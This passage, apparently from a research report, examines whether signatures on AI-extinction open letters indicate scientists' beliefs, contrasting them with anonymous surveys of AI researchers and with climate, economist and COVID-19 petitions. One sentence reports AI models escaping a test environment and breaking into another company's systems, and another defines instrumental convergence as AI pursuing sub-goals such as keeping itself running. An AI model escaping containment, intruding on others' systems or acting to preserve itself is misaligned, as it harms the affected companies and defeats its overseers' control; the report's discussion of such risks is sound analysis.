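### A short text with a large demand

The effects of length and of making a demand can't be separated in the 2023 statements, because only the long one made a demand. The Future of Life Institute's next campaign, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, helps separate them because it makes a demand in only 30 words. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in".

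Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, but Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed them among the notable absentees from this one. Musk, who had supported the pause, was also absent. Keeping the statement short was evidently not enough to get the companies' leaders to sign once it included a call for a ban. Their fears might also have faded in two years, but the proposed ban is a simpler explanation, since it would restrict their businesses.

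The total kept growing despite the demand. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatures early on, a later copy of the statement's page showed 71,390, and the Future of Life Institute now shows 134,015. The 71,390 included 5,000 from a petition run by the campaign group Ekō. With so many members of the public on the list, we can learn very little about scientists from the total.

The launch announcement by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, highlights five Nobel laureates. Their fields give a small glimpse of the scientists involved:

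| Laureate | Prize | Outside machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Physics | No, he won for work on neural networks |
| Frank Wilczek | Physics | Yes |
| John C. Mather | Physics | Yes |
| Daron Acemoğlu | Economics | Yes |
| Beatrice Fihn | Peace | Not a scientist; she led the anti-nuclear campaign that won |

Three of the five are therefore scientists outside machine learning. Wilczek signed the 2015 letter and Acemoğlu signed the pause letter, but none of the three appears on the October 2024 copy of the extinction statement. Mather had also signed the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons* (2024). Three people can't show what physicists or economists think, and laureates who sign public appeals may be unusually willing to do so.

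The 30-word statement still left room for interpretation. In the same announcement, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts "want to ban" superintelligence, while Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The introduction above the statement lists worries ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to extinction, so signatories could differ about the danger as well as the remedy.

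The Center for AI Safety reported that the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement doesn't explain how a moratorium would work. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of the statement as a campaign, but it implies that people can sign before they agree on what they are asking for.

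### Two statements from July 2026

In July 2026, a meeting of Nobel peace laureates and other experts in Rome produced a much narrower text. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that their Rome Declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. A person could support it out of fear of nuclear war while thinking that AI on its own doesn't threaten humanity's survival.

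Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) stressed that the text does not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told her that "they don't want a pause."

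Amodei signed this text, though he had not signed the call for a prohibition. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, also signed, whereas Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement at its launch. The wording probably helped, because it is easier for a company to accept a demand to prepare for a slowdown than a demand to stop. But the signatories also had new reasons for concern, because OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of that news.

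*Pacing the Frontier* doesn't show what biologists, physicists or economists believe, because its signatories all came from AI companies. A chemist's absence from the list shows only that she didn't work for an AI company.

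## What does a signature, or its absence, say about belief?

A signature makes it more likely that a person holds the belief in question, though often by less than readers assume. Only a tiny share of each field has signed the AI statements, so a missing signature is almost no evidence either way.

### A field of 10,000 scientists

In a hypothetical field of 10,000 scientists, 20 per cent believe that AI could cause human extinction. A campaign asks all 10,000 to sign a statement about that risk. Ten per cent of the 2,000 believers sign. So do 2 per cent of the other 8,000, perhaps because they want more regulation or read the text carelessly.

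That makes 200 signatures from believers and 160 from everyone else, so 3.6 per cent of the field signs. About 56 per cent of the signatories hold the belief, compared with 20 per cent of the whole field. A signature is therefore good evidence of belief, but treating all 360 signatories as believers would be wrong in 160 cases.

Of the 9,640 scientists who didn't sign, 1,800, or about 19 per cent, believe in the risk. Learning that a particular scientist didn't sign should therefore lower the estimated chance that she believes in it only slightly, from 20 per cent to 19 per cent.

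Her absence is even weaker evidence of what she believes if the campaign reached few people. Suppose it reached only 1,000 of the 10,000, chosen without regard to their beliefs, and the same proportions of believers and non-believers signed. The list would have 36 names, and 19.9 per cent of the people not on it would be believers.

When few people sign a statement, not signing shows little about belief, whatever people's reasons for signing. Absence is most informative if every signatory is a believer. In that case, if 2,000 of 10,000 people are believers and 360 sign, 1,640 of the 9,640 others are believers, or 17 per cent compared with 20 per cent of the whole group. Real signing rates are far lower than 3.6 per cent. At the American physicists' rate of about 7 in 10,000, at least 19.9 per cent of those who didn't sign would be believers.

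A missing signature would be much stronger evidence against belief if nearly all believers signed. If 90 per cent of the 2,000 believers signed, along with 2 per cent of the others, only 2.5 per cent of the non-signatories would hold the belief. This could happen in a small department where a popular colleague asks everyone to sign. When someone refuses in public and gives a reason, as Yann LeCun did with the pause letter, the evidence comes from what the person said rather than from the missing signature.

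### Why the signing rate doesn't give the share of believers

A second invented field has three times as many believers as the first but exactly the same number of signatures.

| | First field | Second field |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists, all of them asked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Believers | 2,000 (20%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Believers who sign | 200 (10% of believers) | 300 (5% of believers) |
| Others who sign | 160 (2% of others) | 60 (1.5% of others) |
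| All signatories | 360 (3.6%) | 360 (3.6%) |
| Share of signatories who believe | 56% | 83% |
| Share of non-signatories who believe | 19% | 59% |

Anyone who saw only the two lists would conclude that the fields were equally worried. The signing rate depends on three unknown quantities:

signing rate = b × p + (1 − b) × q

Here b is the share of the field who believe, p is the chance that a believer signs, and q is the chance that anyone else in the field signs. Dividing the number of signatories by the size of the field gives only the left-hand side of the equation, and many combinations of b, p and q produce the same value.

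Knowing how p compares with q doesn't help much. Suppose researchers established that believers are five times as likely to sign as other people. The 3.6 per cent signing rate would still fit a field with 20 per cent believers, if 10 per cent of them sign, or a field with 60 per cent believers, if about 5.3 per cent of them sign.

Interviews with signatories don't solve the problem either. They can show what share of signatories hold the belief, but not how many people hold it and didn't sign. Learning that requires asking non-signatories.

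The ratio of p to q determines how much one signature should change an estimate about one person. In the first field the ratio is five, so a signature changes the odds that a scientist believes from 1:4 to 5:4. If believers and others were equally likely to sign, a signature would not be evidence of belief.

### Why believers don't sign and others do

Some people who agree with a statement don't sign it because they never hear about it, and others because they dislike petitions. Both reasons applied to an economist who opposed the American government's 2009 stimulus package but didn't sign a petition against it. In Cafe Hayek's *Stimulus petition* (2009), he explained that he hadn't known about the petition and probably wouldn't have signed it anyway, because he usually disagrees with something in the text and finds it odd that people should care about lists of economists.

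Although David Henderson is one of the most frequent signatories of American economists' petitions, he wrote on Econlib that he had refused a fair number. He turns a petition down if he rejects an important statement in it, even when he supports the conclusion. He also turned down a petition against a tax on California oil producers, though he opposed the tax, because he thought a major part of the argument was misleading. Tyler Cowen, another economist, has signed once or twice but doesn't like doing it, partly because he doesn't "understand the game", as he put it in Marginal Revolution's *Economists' petitions* (2010).

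Some scientists object on principle to signing statements about scientific questions. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, has signed open letters on ethical issues but declines any that claim to settle a scientific matter. In *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (2020), he argued that counting votes is a poor way to reach scientific conclusions and that few findings fit into a paragraph. The extinction statement is about priorities, but it also implies a factual claim about risk, so a scientist who follows his rule might refuse to sign it despite being very worried.

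Some employers forbid their staff to sign public statements, according to *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010), a study of climate researchers. Such a rule lowers the signing rate of believers and sceptics alike. It could also distort comparisons between disciplines, since a field with many people in government laboratories or large companies might supply fewer names than one whose members mostly work at universities.

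Reputation and colleagues can influence whether people sign. A biologist whose department thinks AI risk is science fiction may not sign, and one whose friends have all signed may join them without much thought. Ioannidis described what he called "covert coercion", in which senior academics encourage their staff to sign and younger people go along to avoid seeming defiant. He gave no figures for how often this happens.

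Finally, people can sign a statement to support its cause without holding the belief it expresses, as Bruce Schneier did with the extinction statement. In the example above, he would be one of the 160.

The size of that group varies from one petition to the next, and researchers have measured it at least once. In 2019, 854 scientists signed a commentary in Nature that urged researchers to stop using the concept of statistical significance. Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2019) sent all of them an anonymous questionnaire for *Petitions in scientific argumentation*, and 248 answered.

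Only 15 per cent of those who answered agreed with every word, but another 78 per cent agreed with most of it. Six people, or 2 per cent, thought that giving up statistical significance was mostly not appropriate, the opposite of what they had signed. That is far below the 44 per cent of non-believers in the invented example, though the share might be higher among the 606 people who didn't reply.

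The same questionnaire included a question about what signatories had expected their signatures to achieve. Of those who answered, 83 per cent had hoped to draw attention to the argument, and 31 per cent thought the signatures would make it more convincing. About 17 per cent had signed based on a summary, without reading the draft.

Hardwicke and Ioannidis also checked the publications of a random 100 of the 854 signatories. Of these, 62 had published an article with quantitative data in 2018, and 43 of those had used the term "statistical significance" or something close to it in their latest such article. They may have changed their minds since, or journal editors may have insisted on the phrase. Ioannidis had publicly opposed the commentary, so he had an interest in showing that its support was shallow. But the survey's data are open, and its main result is that most signatories broadly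 agreed with the commentary.

### Is a public signature better evidence than a survey answer?

Daniel Klein, an economist who has studied petitions, thinks public judgements are better than anonymous ones because an economist who publishes an opinion under his own name invites challenges, and so has a reason to think first. Bet On It's *Wanted* quotes him making this argument about published articles. He and David Hedengren made a similar case for petitions in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They called petitioning "more meaningful than voting" because signatories openly support a specific statement.

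Suppose signing becomes embarrassing in the invented field, so that only 2 per cent of believers and 0.1 per cent of others do it. The list shrinks from 360 names to 48, but 40 of them, or 83 per cent, are now believers. The embarrassment has driven away most of the signers who weren't believers, but also four fifths of the believers who would have signed, so a missing name is now even weaker evidence of what someone believes.

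Machine-learning researchers may have taken such a risk in the years when, according to David Krueger, they feared for their jobs if they raised the subject. What a chemist or an astronomer risked by signing is less clear. Her colleagues might have teased her, but few people in her field consider views on AI when they decide on grants or promotions. If she risked less, her signature is weaker evidence of belief than that of a young AI researcher who signed the same text.

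There are good reasons to trust a signature less than a survey answer. The risk of signing may depend more on a person's job than on how strongly they believe the statement, so a list can be full of tenured professors and leave out postdocs who are equally worried. Signing can also bring rewards, such as appearing beside Nobel laureates or pleasing the head of the department. Where refusing is more awkward than signing, Klein's argument implies that a refusal is the stronger evidence of belief.

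People also sign to have an effect. *Devided we stand* (2023), a working paper on economists' petitions, treats them as one of the tools economists use to influence public policy. Someone who wants AI companies to be regulated may sign a stronger claim than they would make in private. Respondents to an anonymous questionnaire have less reason to exaggerate, because each answer is only a small part of a percentage, though those who expect newspapers to report the results could still slant their answers.

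Klein's argument works best for one person whose circumstances are known. If a scientist signs against her employer's wishes and gains nothing by it, she probably believes the statement. The argument doesn't help estimate how many people in a field agree, because whatever makes signing hard also stops an unknown number of believers from signing.

### Climate researchers

Anderegg and colleagues inferred beliefs partly from signatures. They divided 1,372 climate researchers into those convinced that human emissions had caused much of the recent warming and those unconvinced. They classed researchers as unconvinced if they had signed sceptical statements, and as convinced if they had signed one of four statements in favour of climate policy or contributed to the physical science volume of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

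The researchers then used Google Scholar to compare how much the two groups had published and how often other scientists had cited them. About 97 per cent of the leading scientists were in the convinced group, and only one of the top fifty was in the other group.

Critics objected that contributing to a report is not the same as endorsing it. Anderegg and colleagues replied that anyone who rejected the report's most basic conclusions would probably have stepped down. They reported that 117 of the 619 IPCC contributors had signed a statement in favour and only one a sceptical statement. They also got similar results when they left out IPCC authorship.

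Those figures also show that a missing signature is weak evidence of disbelief. About 500 of the 619 contributors, roughly four in five, had signed none of the statements, although almost all of them presumably accepted the findings of the report they had helped to write. The four statements also recommended policies, which may have put some contributors off.

The researchers had lists from both sides, so they could check for mistakes. If people had signed carelessly, many names should have appeared in both groups. Only three of the 1,372 did, and two of those three people had unwittingly added themselves to a statement they didn't support. Other lists have had worse problems. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, a study of misleading arguments about climate change, reports that 12 of the 105 people named on the sceptical Leipzig Declaration of 1995 denied signing it.

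Raw counts of names would have been badly misleading. According to Skeptical Science, 99.9 per cent of the Oregon Petition's signatories aren't climate scientists. Publication records helped because ranking people by their work on the climate separates the few who study it from the many with some other science degree.

The method still has weaknesses. In *What do climate scientists think?*, the climate scientists Gavin and Eric (2010) wrote that researchers resort to such proxies because so few scientists answer surveys. They noted that citation figures are imperfect, that people with similar names get mixed up, and that a signatory may not believe every point in a statement. They thought the letters were probably valid indicators of political preferences, which is a weaker claim than saying the letters measure scientific belief.

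Signatures also go out of date. One researcher complained that Anderegg and colleagues had put him in the wrong group because of a statement he signed in 1992. Other critics called the study a blacklist, and Eric thought that some of the classifications in the underlying database were unacceptable. Anderegg and colleagues replied that they had published no names and had only combined lists that people had joined voluntarily.

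The strongest support for the 97 per cent figure comes from outside the study. Anderegg and colleagues conceded that they couldn't speak for scientists who had neither signed a statement nor worked on the IPCC report. They pointed to a 2009 survey by Doran and Zimmerman, in which 97 per cent of actively publishing climate researchers said that human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Without such surveys, nobody could have known whether the researchers missing from the lists agreed with those on them.

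### Economists who sign often

In *Economist Petitions* (2010), Hedengren, Klein and Milton collected 35 American petitions dated 1994 to 2009, with 10,792 signatures from 6,030 people. They classed 15 as increasing liberty (such as one against trade protection) and 13 as reducing it (such as one for a higher minimum wage). The other seven didn't fit either group.

Very few economists regularly signed petitions on both sides. In their article for the Cato Institute, Klein and Hedengren report that 589 economists signed at least three petitions of the first kind and 230 signed at least three of the second. Only one person did both. If the two had been unrelated among the 5,884 people who signed any of the 28 petitions, about 23 people would have done both.

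Repeated signatures that lean the same way are good evidence of a stable outlook. A person might sign one petition as a favour to a friend, but favours and accidents are unlikely to produce several signatures on the same side. However, this evidence covers only the 818 economists who signed at least three petitions on one side, or 14 per cent of the total. The rest signed too seldom to show a pattern.

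The outlook itself is harder to describe. Peter Dorman, an economist and one of the second group's most frequent signers, replied that there are other ideas of liberty and that he doesn't oppose liberty under them. Henderson, who reported the reply on Econlib (2010), wasn't persuaded and shares the researchers' view of liberty. The two groups would be just as separate under other labels, but the dispute shows that researchers can sort signatories correctly and still describe their beliefs in words the signatories would reject.

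Klein and Hedengren concluded that ideas about liberty are fundamental to economists' thinking, "or at least those who like to sign petitions". The qualification matters because an economist who supports both free trade and a higher minimum wage may see less reason to sign either camp's petitions. A profession with many moderates could therefore still produce two lists of signatories with almost no overlap.

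Two of the petitions show how easy it is to forget this. In November 2008, 387 economists signed a call for federal spending to boost the economy, and in January 2009, 203 signed the Cato Institute's petition against the stimulus. *Did "Most" Economists Support the Stimulus?* (Staley, 2010) used these figures from the study to conclude that economists had not reached a consensus.

The 203 names prove that some economists disagreed. The 387 supporters were 66 per cent of the 590 signatories, but nothing suggests that the same share of all economists supported the spending. That share might have been 40 or 90 per cent, depending on how hard each organisation recruited and how many people, like the economist on Cafe Hayek, agreed with a petition they had never seen. Staley acknowledged that the views of economists overall were unknown, so it is hard to see how he could rule out a broad consensus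 with a few hundred dissenters.

### Two statements on COVID-19

In autumn 2020, two rival documents set out strategies for the pandemic. The signatories of the Great Barrington Declaration wanted to protect people at high risk and were much more critical of lockdowns. The signatories of the John Snow Memorandum doubted that targeted protection was possible and thought it unethical to aim for herd immunity through infection. Supporters of the memorandum often dismissed the declaration as a fringe view.

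*Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow* (Ioannidis, 2022) tested that by looking up the original signatories in a database of highly cited scientists, roughly the top 2 per cent of each field. The database included 21 of the declaration's 47 original signatories (45 per cent) and 15 of the memorandum's 34 (44 per cent). Random samples of 30 from the longer lists contained five and three such scientists, a difference that could easily be chance.

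The result shows only that both documents attracted some very eminent scientists. Ioannidis also suggested that the declaration's position might be the more common one among the most cited scientists, but his data can't show that. The database holds at least 100,000 people, and he found 36 of them among the original signatories. The organisers had recruited those early signatories, so the comparison reflects whom each side could attract more than how eminent scientists divided.

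The full lists are no better for this purpose. By April 2021, the declaration's website showed a count of 13,796 medical and public health scientists, nearly four times the 3,600 names on the memorandum's website. But it gave names and affiliations for only 443 of the declaration's scientists.

Ioannidis also counted Twitter followers. All 34 original signatories of the memorandum had personal accounts, compared with 19 of the declaration's 47, and he argued that this may have made the memorandum seem more dominant than it was. He used the Kardashian index, which divides a scientist's followers by the number expected from their citations (about 825 followers for 10,000 citations). The blogger Orac (2022), in *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian*, objected that the index was a joke, invented to mock scientists' obsession with citation counts, and that neither Ioannidis nor the peer reviewers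 seemed to have noticed. The citation comparison doesn't depend on the index, but the argument about social media is weaker because the study didn't measure what anyone thought of the two documents.

Ioannidis acknowledged that the majority of the most influential scientists had signed neither document. He wrote that they may have feared abuse, agreed fully with neither side, or avoided petitions in general. He signed neither himself, and given his rule about petitions on scientific matters, nobody could tell from his absence which strategy he preferred.

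### Does AI have anything similar?

The closest thing to an opposing list on AI is the BCS letter, which denies that AI is an existential threat but is mostly about professional standards. A person can sign both that letter and the pause letter without contradiction, so names that appear on both aren't evidence of careless signing in the way they were in the climate study, where the two sets of statements contradicted each other on the same question.

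A better test would use two one-sentence statements, one affirming and one denying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An organisation such as a national chemical society could send both to all its members on the same day. Chemists who dislike petitions would ignore both, so their silence would no longer make their field look sceptical. The ratio of signatures would roughly match the ratio of opinions if both sides were equally willing to sign, but they might not be, because people who see no danger often see no reason to sign anything about it.

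Many people have signed more than one AI statement. Judging by the economists, a physicist who has signed several is more likely to be truly concerned than one who has signed only one. But the economists had 13 petitions on one side and 15 on the other, so their choices showed what they would refuse to sign. Most of the AI statements lean the same way, so a person who signs all of them might just be inclined to sign statements.

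Publication records would be less useful for judging expertise on AI risk than they were for climate change. A long list of papers on the climate shows that a climatologist has relevant knowledge, but a chemist's papers only show that she is good at chemistry. Some scientists have part of the relevant expertise. A virologist can judge how much harm an engineered virus might do, but that doesn't qualify her to judge whether people could lose control of an AI system. Ioannidis made the same complaint about petitions on COVID-19, since microbiologists might know too little about economics and economists too little about viruses.

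Publication records could still improve the denominators. Counting everyone who recently published in physics journals would include physicists in companies and national laboratories, whom the figures for college teachers leave out. That would give a more accurate signing rate for physics, but the rate would be equally consistent with 20 per cent or 60 per cent of physicists believing in the risk.

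## How do signatures compare with anonymous surveys?

Anonymous surveys give a better picture of what a group believes than lists of signatories do, because they also count the people who disagree or aren't sure. The large surveys suggest that many AI researchers see a real chance of human extinction, though few think it likely. But nearly all the surveys on this subject cover AI researchers or people who already work on AI risk. No published survey appears to have asked biologists, physicists or chemists in general about this risk and reported the answers by field.

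### How do the two methods differ?

| | Signatures on the AI statements | Anonymous surveys |
|---|---|---|
| People approached | Those the organisers contact, plus anyone who comes across the text | A group the researchers define, or a random part of it |
| What they respond to | One fixed text | Several questions, sometimes in more than one wording |
| People who respond | Those who agree enough to add their names | Those willing to give up the time, often 5 to 20 per cent |
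| Doubt | No way to express it | A low probability, or a "neutral" answer |
| Disagreement | Looks the same as never having seen the text | Counted |
| Names | Public | Hidden, so nobody can check or challenge one person's answer |

The invitation can affect the results as much as the questions do. The organisers of an open letter have to show people the text, so anyone who dislikes it drops out, whereas survey researchers can keep the subject vague. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times, told them only that its 2023 questionnaire was about "the future of AI progress", according to its *FAQ*.

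Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller, two philosophers then at Oxford, appealed directly to sceptics in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. In their invitation, which they reproduce in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025), they promised anonymity and asked leading AI researchers to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

### What have AI researchers told surveys?

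The best-known figures come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The team emailed everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) responded.

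Each person received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and gave the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or the period.

| Cause or period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
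| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The medians are not quite consistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because the second includes the first, yet its median is twice as high. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version of the question. But the wording evidently affects the answers, so 5 per cent is not a precise measurement.

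The outcome is also broader than the one in the extinction statement. A researcher who expects machines to take power from people without killing them could answer 50 per cent here and still think extinction very unlikely.

Grace and colleagues also asked almost everyone in their survey how good or bad it would be for humanity if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Of those who answered, 58 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and about one in ten gave at least a 25 per cent chance. The share of researchers who "believe in" the danger could therefore be 58, 38 or about 10 per cent, depending on the threshold used. Signatories each choose their own threshold, and other people can't tell from a signature what it was.

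Two other survey questions are close to the requests in the open letters. Like the 2015 letter's signatories, 70 per cent of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more. Fewer favoured slower progress, the option closest to the pause letter's request. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Only 5 per cent chose "much slower". Slightly more AI researchers therefore wanted to speed up than to slow down, which the pause letter's 31,810 signatures could not have shown.

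These answers are now three years old, and some of the researchers' opinions were already changing quickly. In the 2022 survey, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047, though the median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5 per cent. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and later described the results as "coming soon", but they don't seem to have appeared. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compares chatbots' answers with people's, still used the 2023 survey for the human answers.

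#### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London survey from the summer of 2024, which reached more people with a different kind of question. The first results appeared in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The team invited 99,516 randomly chosen people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. It reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4 per cent, which matches the number of responses the team analysed.

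O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to write an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories. Existential risk made up 3.4 per cent of answers, far behind malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent). That share depends partly on the sorting, because the researchers put worries about controlling AI, about superintelligent or sentient systems and about human disempowerment in separate categories. Adding those three raises the figure to at most about 10 per cent.

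The survey shows that extinction is not the main worry of most AI researchers. Struckman and Kupiec found much the same when they interviewed signatories of the pause letter. Karanam, a member of the survey team, overstates the result in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Similarly, only 1.3 per cent named harm to the environment as their main worry, but that does not mean the rest think AI does the environment no harm.

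O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities, as the AI Impacts survey does, treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, notes that O'Donovan's London team had a lower response rate and says it doesn't appear to report any attempt to measure whether non-respondents thought differently. Both criticisms seem fair. The London question is better for learning what researchers care about, while the AI Impacts questions are better for learning whether they think extinction is possible.

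Surveys can also record mixed views. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Someone with that opinion could reasonably have signed the extinction statement, the BCS letter calling AI a force for good, or neither.

#### Agreeing with both sides

A much smaller survey shows how much the choice of statement can change the apparent result. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses (10 per cent). Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43 per cent agreed that such risks "are generally overstated".

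The two figures add up to 120 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements. A researcher can consistently think that her colleagues ought to worry about a danger and that newspapers exaggerate it. But if separate campaigns had collected signatures for the two statements, each could have presented her as a supporter.

Field also tested how well people knew the arguments. About 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned people were the least familiar with such ideas. They may be unconcerned because they haven't come across the arguments, or they may not have looked into the arguments because they find the subject implausible.

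### Why a low probability can go with wide agreement

The extinction statement is about priorities, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the survey median of 5 per cent, although news reports often present the two together as if it did. If five chemists put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60 per cent, their median is 5 per cent and their mean is 17 per cent, close to the AI Impacts figures.

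Whether the five agree with the extinction statement depends on how likely a disaster has to be before they call it a global priority. Four of them agree if they all set the bar at 1 per cent, but only two agree if they all set it at 10 per cent, even though their median estimate is 5 per cent in both cases.

Scientists can all agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority without any of them expecting extinction. For example, five scientists might each put the chance at 2 per cent and think that anything above 1 per cent is high enough to make reducing it a global priority.

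### Has anyone used the extinction statement as a survey question?

The closest comparison with the list of signatories would be an anonymous survey of scientists that used the statement's exact wording. At least three polls have used that wording, but none surveyed scientists as a group.

In July 2023, YouGov asked American voters about the sentence for the AI Policy Institute, a campaign group. Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students about it for the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024). The most recent poll was in March 2026, at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares all three polls.

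| Respondents | Number | Agreed with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| American voters, July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Audience at the Harvard talk, before it began, March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

The sentence was identical each time, so the range from 40 to 93 per cent must come from differences in who answered, when and in what setting. The talk was about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so most of its audience was probably already interested in the subject. The students could also choose "neutral", so 40 per cent agreement doesn't mean that 60 per cent disagreed.

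The Harvard audience is the only one of the three that included a known number of working scientists. Eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers, and another 23 worked in a scientific field outside academia. Kestin and Soares don't give the disciplines of these 31 people or report their answers separately. They found no significant difference between the 25 people attached to a university and everyone else, but with numbers that small they could have detected only a large difference.

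One advantage of this poll is that the same people also gave a probability. Before the talk, 57 per cent put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40 per cent or more, assuming AI companies carry on "largely unimpeded". Since 93 per cent agreed with the extinction statement's sentence, at least 36 per cent of the audience must have agreed with it while putting the chance below 40 per cent. Agreeing with the sentence therefore does not show that a person expects extinction.

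The share of people in the poll who agreed strongly rose from 73 per cent before the talk to 85 per cent about an hour later. Some may have found Soares convincing, and others may have felt they ought to agree. Signatories who receive the statement from an enthusiastic colleague are in a similar position, but nobody records what they thought beforehand.

Among the undergraduates, those who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree that extinction risk deserves to be taken seriously. This does not show that scientists with no training in AI would agree less often than AI researchers. Students who were already worried may be more likely to choose the class, and Harvard students who have never studied AI are not representative of professors in other fields, such as chemistry.

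### Have surveys reached scientists outside machine learning?

The closest thing to a result by field comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose organisers asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version of the AI Impacts paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, includes the results. The 95 per cent intervals show how much each median might have changed with a different sample of people.

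| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in existential risk generally | 4.75% | 1.9 to 14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49 to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1 to 4.03% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 0.38% | 0.1 to 0.75% |

The nuclear and biological specialists gave a slightly lower answer than the AI experts, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. Their median of 2 per cent still suggests some concern about AI, whereas the extinction statement's list alone, with its single nuclear scientist, could lead a reader to conclude that people who study nuclear dangers don't worry about it.

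However, the groups are small, with 59 AI, nuclear and biological experts altogether. The nuclear and biological experts also specialise in catastrophes, which is unusual in their disciplines, so other physicists and biologists might give quite different answers.

#### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Of the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at think tanks (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Economics was the only science outside machine learning with its own category.

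In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers under two assumptions about how quickly AI improves.

| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
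|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The fivefold difference between the two scenarios by 2100 suggests that much of the disagreement about risk may be disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Two economists could give the same answers for each scenario and still disagree about whether AI is dangerous, because one expects rapid progress and the other doesn't. The extinction statement and most surveys don't separate the question of how fast AI will progress from the question of how dangerous it would be at a given pace.

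The institute's summary gives one median for all the experts, so it doesn't show how the economists answered. If the institute published their answers separately, economics would have both a survey result and a count of signatories (seven on the extinction statement). The survey result would still cover only economists whom the institute chose for a panel about AI, and it would be about deaths on an enormous scale rather than extinction.

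#### The Delphi study of AI risk experts

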